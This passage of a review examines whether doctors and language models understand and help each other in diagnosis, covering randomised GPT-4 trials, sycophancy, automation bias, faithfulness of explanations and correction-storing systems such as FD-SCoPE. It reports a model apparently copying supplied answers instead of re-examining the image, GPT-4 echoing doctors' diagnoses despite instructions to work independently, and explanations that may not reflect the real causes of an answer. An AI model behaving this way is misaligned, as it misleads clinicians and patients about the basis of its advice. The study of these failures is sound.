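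|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the machine | 15 | 8 | 11 |

The result of 19 out of 20 for communication between the model and the radiologist on X-rays is less impressive than it sounds. In 15 of those sessions, the model revised its answer after the database had sent it the correct diagnosis and the expert's report. Both sides ratified the model's first answer immediately in only four, and these were the only X-ray sessions that were strong for the human side.

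Suppose the model's first answer is pneumonia and the database returns "refute: fluid around the lung", with a report describing the fluid. If the model then answers "fluid around the lung" and paraphrases the report, the database ratifies the answer, and the session counts as two-way intelligible and as ultra-strong for the machine. But the model could have copied the answer without finding the fluid on the image. Mestha and colleagues allowed the model to revise only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. This safeguard makes copying alone a less complete explanation, but the experiment still can't distinguish a model that re-examined the image from one that repeated what it was sent. A better test would have used a database that sent only a hint ("look at the lower left") or sometimes sent a wrong diagnosis.

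In the X-ray experiment, the human side scored zero because a database took the human's place and could not revise. The chemists could revise, so their zero is more interesting, but it doesn't prove that they never learned from the model. A single refutation disqualifies a session from being strong, so a session in which a chemist first refuted a plan and later revised her own would not count.

The remaining weakness is that the judge comparing the reports was apparently the same version of Claude that had written one of them. If the judge tends to treat vague reports as consistent with precise ones, it will have counted too many sessions as intelligible. A radiologist might have rejected some of the explanations it accepted.

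The experiment shows that the protocol can run with a language model and that the model's answers change in response to text from the other side. It doesn't show that a radiologist and a model would understand each other.

### Fifty doctors with GPT-4

Earlier trials with real doctors measured diagnostic performance, not intelligibility. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual reference works and search engines. Each physician had an hour for up to six difficult cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been publicly released, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them.

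For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders gave points for every part of the answer, without knowing which group it came from.

Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, hardly better than the 74 per cent for doctors without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8. Surprisingly, when the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases by itself with a carefully developed prompt, it scored 92 per cent, much higher than the doctors who had access to it.

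*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't measure why the advantage disappeared. The doctors may have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but these are hypotheses. The review also interprets the main result as a bounded null, since the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

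The result may also depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial from the same period, 92 physicians answered questions about treatment and care rather than diagnosis, such as how to choose between reasonable plans. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

### A chatbot with instructions to collaborate

Goh and colleagues had suggested that a better-designed exchange might help, and several of them worked on the next trial. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic collaborator. It was told to make its own assessment of the case, set out where this agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, criticise both, and invite discussion.

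The researchers randomised the physicians to one of two workflows. Twenty-seven got the model's opinion from the start. The other 43 first answered alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its reply and decided whether to revise their answers. The cases and scoring were the same as in the earlier trial, so the results can be compared, although Goh's figures are medians and Everett's are averages.

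| Who answered | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the model | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with an ordinary chatbot | 76% | |
| Doctors first, then the collaborative chatbot | | 82% |
| Collaborative chatbot first, then doctors | | 85% |
| Model alone | 92% | 87–90% |

(Everett and colleagues give the last figure as 90 per cent in one place and 87 in another.)

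Doctors scored significantly higher with either workflow than they did unaided, and the two workflows did not differ significantly from each other. However, the unaided score of 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who then consulted the model, not from a separate control group, so some of their improvement might have come from going over the case a second time. That can't explain the 85 per cent in the other group, who saw the model's opinion before answering, and the unaided score is close to that of the control group in 2024. The benefit is probably real, but its size is less certain than it looks in the table.

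It's also unclear how much the collaborative instructions contributed to the result, because nobody randomised doctors between the ordinary chatbot and the collaborative one. In the later trial, a member of the research team showed participants how to paste the entire case into the chatbot. Doctors in the earlier trial could use it as they liked, and some may have typed only a short question. The later group also had more experience with such tools.

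Neither trial tested the parts of diagnosis that come before the written summary, because a clinician had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided what to include. GPT-4 is an old model, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. But improving the model doesn't solve the problem of getting doctors to benefit from one that outperforms them, and may well make it worse.

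### Who changed whose answer

The doctors did change their answers. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor had read the model's opinion, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one, but the declines matter because in those cases the doctor would have done better without the model.

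Little of this came about through discussion. Fourteen of these 43 doctors sent the model only the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading its reply. Others were more conversational, sending messages such as "Yes, that is a great thought", and thanked the model more often than the doctors who had read its opinion first.

Everett and colleagues wanted the model's assessment to be independent of the doctor's, and instructed it to analyse the case before considering what the doctor had written. When they read the transcripts, they began to suspect that it hadn't. They took 29 cases from each workflow, matched by vignette, and compared the model's five diagnoses with the three that doctors had given before seeing any AI output.

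| | Model had not seen the doctor's answers | Model had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses on the model's list | 3% | 48% |
| All of the doctor's next steps on the model's list | 24% | 52% |

The first row represents about 1 of 29 cases, compared with 14 of 29. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

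The instruction could not have guaranteed independence, because the doctor's answers were already in the text the model was processing, and telling it to disregard them didn't remove them. The model didn't always follow its other instructions either, and in about 10 per cent of these cases it left out the comparison of the two opinions. Software could easily ensure independence by sending the model the case alone, saving its opinion, and only then adding the doctor's.

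A doctor who sees her three diagnoses on the model's list will naturally feel that a second opinion has confirmed them, but the model may be repeating what she told it. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar defect, since its alerts partly reflected orders that doctors had already placed.

The doctors and the model therefore influenced each other, though little of this seems to have been persuasion. The doctors adopted some of the model's suggestions, and the model's list moved towards the doctor's before the two had discussed anything. The main results don't show how often a doctor's objection made the model withdraw a diagnosis, or how often the model successfully defended one.

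### Agreement with a mistaken doctor

Everett and colleagues link their finding to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the person using them. They trace it to a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. People tend to like being agreed with, so the method rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

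Their figures don't show how often the model went along with a doctor who was wrong. Many of the doctors' diagnoses were reasonable, and adding a reasonable diagnosis to a list of five does little harm. But the doctors who answered first scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who read the model's opinion first. This could be because their answers weakened the model's advice, or because doctors are reluctant to abandon an answer they have already written down.

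The chemistry sessions that Mestha and colleagues ran point to a similar problem, since the model could revise even when the revision was no improvement. They call the result paradoxical because the tags could show that the human's message was intelligible to the machine even though the machine's performance had not improved.

Measures that treat revision as a sign of understanding face a serious difficulty, because a useful model has to change its answer when the doctor is right and keep it when she is wrong. Suppose doctors and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the doctor is right in 70 cases and the model in the other 30. The invented figures below compare two models.

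| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the doctor's answer when she is right | 70 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Switches to the doctor's answer when she is wrong | 25 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Total revisions | 95 | 59 |
| Correct final answers | 75 | 83 |

Model A would produce far more "revise" tags, and doctors would probably find it more pleasant to work with, but Model B diagnoses more patients correctly. If Model B never changes its position in a session and only sends refutations, the protocol's definition doesn't count that session as intelligible for the machine, even in the 27 cases where keeping its position was correct.

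To find out which sort of model a hospital has, researchers would need to deliberately give it mistaken objections as well as correct ones, and report separately how often it switches its answer after each kind. An overall rate of agreement would not show this. A trial in which a source of correct answers, like the X-ray database, always stands in for the doctor can measure only how often the model switches after correct objections.

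### When the model is wrong

Trials can reward automation bias when the model is usually right. In the trials with GPT-4, the model did well on most cases, so a doctor who copied everything it wrote would have scored highly. Trials therefore also need to test whether doctors reject the model's wrong answers.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an up-to-date language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. The article distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice despite having evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. Trials that plant wrong answers mostly measure errors of commission. Errors of omission could be more common with a chatbot, since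 nothing in a fluent list of five diagnoses shows that a sixth is missing.

Average results can hide the harm from bad advice. In the chest X-ray study with deliberately biased models, clinicians gained 2.9 percentage points of accuracy from sound advice and lost 11.3 from biased advice. If a language model had the same effects and gave sound advice for nine patients in ten, accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points on average, and a trial might report a success. If its advice were sound for only four in five, the average gain would be close to zero. These figures come from a different kind of model, so the break-even point for a chatbot could be very different. A hospital would need to know both effects to calculate it for any model.

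More recent work has started to treat overreliance as an outcome in its own right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a randomised stress test of a voice assistant used during the consultation. The test uses difficult cases and is designed to measure both diagnostic accuracy and overreliance. The setting is closer to practice than a written vignette because the doctor receives the advice while conducting the consultation. The paper lists an AI company, Medsys AI, among its affiliations, so an independent replication would be valuable.

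### Reasons that sound right

Suppose a language model's output is that a patient probably has a blood clot in the lung, because he has a swollen calf and has just taken a long flight. Both facts are in the notes and support the diagnosis, but they may not be why the model produced it. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the answer. A language model's explanation may not be faithful, because the model generates the reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, as a likely continuation of what came before, and nothing in that process checks them against the computation that led to the diagnosis.

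One way to test the explanation is to delete the calf and the flight from the notes and start a new conversation. If the model still answers "clot", now citing a fast heart rate, the first reasons were not decisive, though they may still have contributed, since several findings can each be enough. Another test is to add something that shouldn't affect the answer. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the addition, it has left out a real cause.

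The comparison by Everett and colleagues is close to a test of the second kind, although they didn't intend it as one. Adding the doctor's answers changed the model's list of diagnoses, even though the model had been told to work independently. Some diagnoses were probably on the list because the doctor had just suggested them, but the model still supported its diagnoses with findings from the case, so a reader would assume that those findings were the reason.

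How much this matters depends on what the doctor wants from the explanation. If she treats it as an argument, she can check it regardless of where it came from. She can see whether the calf is swollen, and she knows how much weight swelling deserves. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts* claims that a rationale helps doctors evaluate an answer, which is reasonable if they use the rationale this way. The reasons pathologists gave PEIRS may not have described how they reached their conclusions either, but the program turned each stated reason into a rule that determined the comment from then on.

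But an explanation written to fit a conclusion is a poor way to detect that the conclusion came from a shortcut. A model that overdiagnosed pneumonia in older patients, as in the biased X-ray study, could still cite a cough and a fever every time. The heat maps in that study at least highlighted the wrong areas, while a well-written explanation might not contain even that clue.

### Language models that explain other models

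Some developers use a conventional model to make the prediction and a language model only to explain that prediction in words. This raises the question of how closely the explanation is tied to the prediction.

*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a random forest predicts whether a patient has diabetes. A language model, which can look up passages in a medical reference work, makes its own prediction and explains it, so the explanation is only loosely tied to the random forest's prediction. The software shows the doctor this explanation only if the two predictions agree. The researchers intend this filter to reduce misleading output, and they present their results as preliminary.

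The two models can agree on a diagnosis for different reasons. The forest might have relied on blood glucose and the language model on body weight, in which case the doctor would read about weight. The filter also removes few mistakes, based on calculations from the published figures. The forest was right for 75 per cent of test patients, the language model for 71 per cent, and they agreed on 82 per cent. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed, so both were right for 64 per cent of patients and both wrong for 18 per cent. About 22 per cent of the explanations that passed the filter therefore supported a wrong diagnosis, compared with an error rate of 25 per cent for the forest alone. The system can also generate explanations from the measurements that most influenced the forest, which would tie the text more closely to the prediction.

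AICare works in that closer way. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. A neural network estimates a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, or a pregnant woman's risk of giving birth early. The screen shows how the estimate has changed from visit to visit and which measurements influenced it most. A language model, instructed to stick to these results, writes a short summary with advice.

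Sixteen clinicians from kidney and obstetrics departments in China, mostly doctors but also nurses and students, judged five cases with AICare and five without. They reported significantly lower workload and significantly more confidence when using it. The researchers compared accuracy only for the eight participants from one hospital, who scored 72.5 per cent with the system and 62.5 per cent without. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the added confidence was a benefit.

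Screen recordings from 12 of the participants showed that experienced clinicians checked the system more, inspecting points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones and more often comparing past trends with current values. Among the eight participants whose accuracy was measured, the five seniors were more accurate with AICare than without it (80 per cent against 56), and the three juniors were less accurate (60 against 73). Neither difference was significant, and three people are far too few to support a conclusion, but the pattern is worrying because it is what we would expect if checking protects clinicians from bad predictions.

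Clinicians had mixed opinions of the written summaries. One obstetrician compared them to a quick consult note, while a chief physician in nephrology called them "boilerplate". Clinicians could question the prediction by looking at the data behind it, but none of the four parts of the interface lets them correct it.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) went further and prevented the language model from describing the results at all. Its assistant answers questions about a decision tree that predicts heart disease. When a user asks why patient 42 got a certain prediction, the language model only chooses which calculation to run and tells the user what it is about to do. Ordinary software runs the calculation and displays the result in a fixed template. The language model never receives the result, so it can't misreport it, and the patient's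 data don't go to an outside company.

The language model can still choose the wrong calculation. The study used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which chose correctly for 87 per cent of a test set of 343 messages. When a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, it chose correctly for only 2 messages in 15. Some of the other models tested picked a patient when the user hadn't named one. When a model chooses wrongly, the user gets an accurate answer to a question she didn't ask, but the screen lists the calculations, so she has a chance to notice.

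The researchers compared this assistant with a dashboard that offered the same explanations through charts and sliders. They excluded five of the ten participants because their questionnaires showed signs that they had used AI dishonestly or otherwise taken part in bad faith for the payment. The remaining five had backgrounds in healthcare, and most were students or recent graduates.

With the conversational assistant, four of the five participants correctly identified the factor that had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the two charts were next to each other. Participants also tended to find the assistant easier to use and its explanations clearer, but they didn't trust it more. The three who gave interviews all wanted a combination of the assistant and the dashboard.

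When asked what kind of model was making the predictions, one participant named Gemini, the chatbot, but they came from the decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake will judge the predictions by how well the chatbot writes, and won't think to ask about the tree's error rate, which was 20 per cent. The tree was also small enough to print on a page and read directly, so the study is more informative about interfaces than about whether this task needs a chatbot.

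### Corrections that outlast the conversation

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors had to start a new conversation for every case so that nothing from one patient would affect the next. This is sensible when patients differ, but anything a doctor had taught the model was lost by the next case. Two people interviewed by Barbu and colleagues complained that they couldn't look back at their earlier questions. A correction made in conversation applies only to that case unless the software stores it and supplies it again, or the developers retrain the model. The pathologist who used PEIRS in 1991 was better off in this respect, because the system kept corrections as rules and applied them to later cases.

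Storage is possible, however. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, published a system in October 2026 that keeps what experts correct. It is called FD-SCoPE, and it answers questions about a table of 159 records of cancer drug trials. It doesn't advise on patients, and it declines requests to do so. The work goes as follows:

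1. A clinician asks, for example, which type of drug each lung cancer trial tested.
2. The language model writes a database query that selects the trials.
3. If the table doesn't contain the answer, the model proposes a rule for deriving it, such as "nivolumab is a PD-1 inhibitor", usually in the form of a short program.
4. The clinician sees the query, the selected trials and the rule, and approves or corrects the answer.
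5. From the corrected values, the model writes a new program. Where there are enough values, the software holds some back and accepts the program only if it also gets at least 90 per cent of those right.
6. The software stores approved queries and programs and reuses them for later questions.

The language model's parameters never change. The system keeps its rules outside the model, where people can read and remove them. This also solves much of the faithfulness problem, because when a stored program derives the answer, the rule on the screen is the one the computer ran. A pathologist using PEIRS had to select each rule's conditions, but here the expert can supply the right answers and let the model work out a rule that produces them.

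In the main test, corrections on 299 questions raised the F1 score, which reflects both wrong and missing answers, from 77.9 to 84.9 per cent on 1,201 other questions. To check whether the system had learned rules or merely memorised answers, the researchers took corrections from only half of the trials. In the other half, the share of correct values rose from 84.1 to 90.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from a few kinds of question whose source text was messy, such as dosing schedules, where the score rose from 21 to 93 per cent.

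No clinician took part in the test. The researchers took the corrections from the reference answers, which were complete, consistent and right by definition. Real experts get tired, disagree with one another and sometimes make mistakes, and a stored mistake would affect every later question of the same kind. Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they showed corrections can carry over to new questions but did not measure how much effort an expert would need to make them. Koh's team took the same shortcut with knee X-rays, as did Mestha's with chest X-rays. When dermatologists moved the sliders themselves, the benefit was much harder to find.

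Even with perfect corrections, the system got much worse at one kind of question. It had correctly answered all 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels. After the corrections, it reused a rule learned for a neighbouring group of questions, and its score fell from 100 to 5.9 per cent. PEIRS was much less likely to fail on this scale because it applied each new rule only to cases covered by the rule being corrected. The researchers conclude that an expert must approve each learned rule before the system uses it. The expert would need to see where the rule will apply as well as what it contains, since the rule that caused the errors presumably worked for the questions it came from.

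Extending this method from a table of trials to the diagnosis of patients would be harder still. Nivolumab is a PD-1 inhibitor in every trial, so one correction can safely be applied everywhere. But suppose a doctor tells a model to ignore a high lactate because the patient has just had a seizure. Storing this as "ignore high lactate" would be dangerous, and even "ignore high lactate after a seizure" would be wrong for a patient who also has sepsis. A language model could prompt the doctor, as PEIRS did, to explain how this patient differs from an earlier one, and the doctor could reply in plain English with a reason that no list of features contained. Someone would then have to check the resulting rule against earlier patients before the model applied it to new ones.
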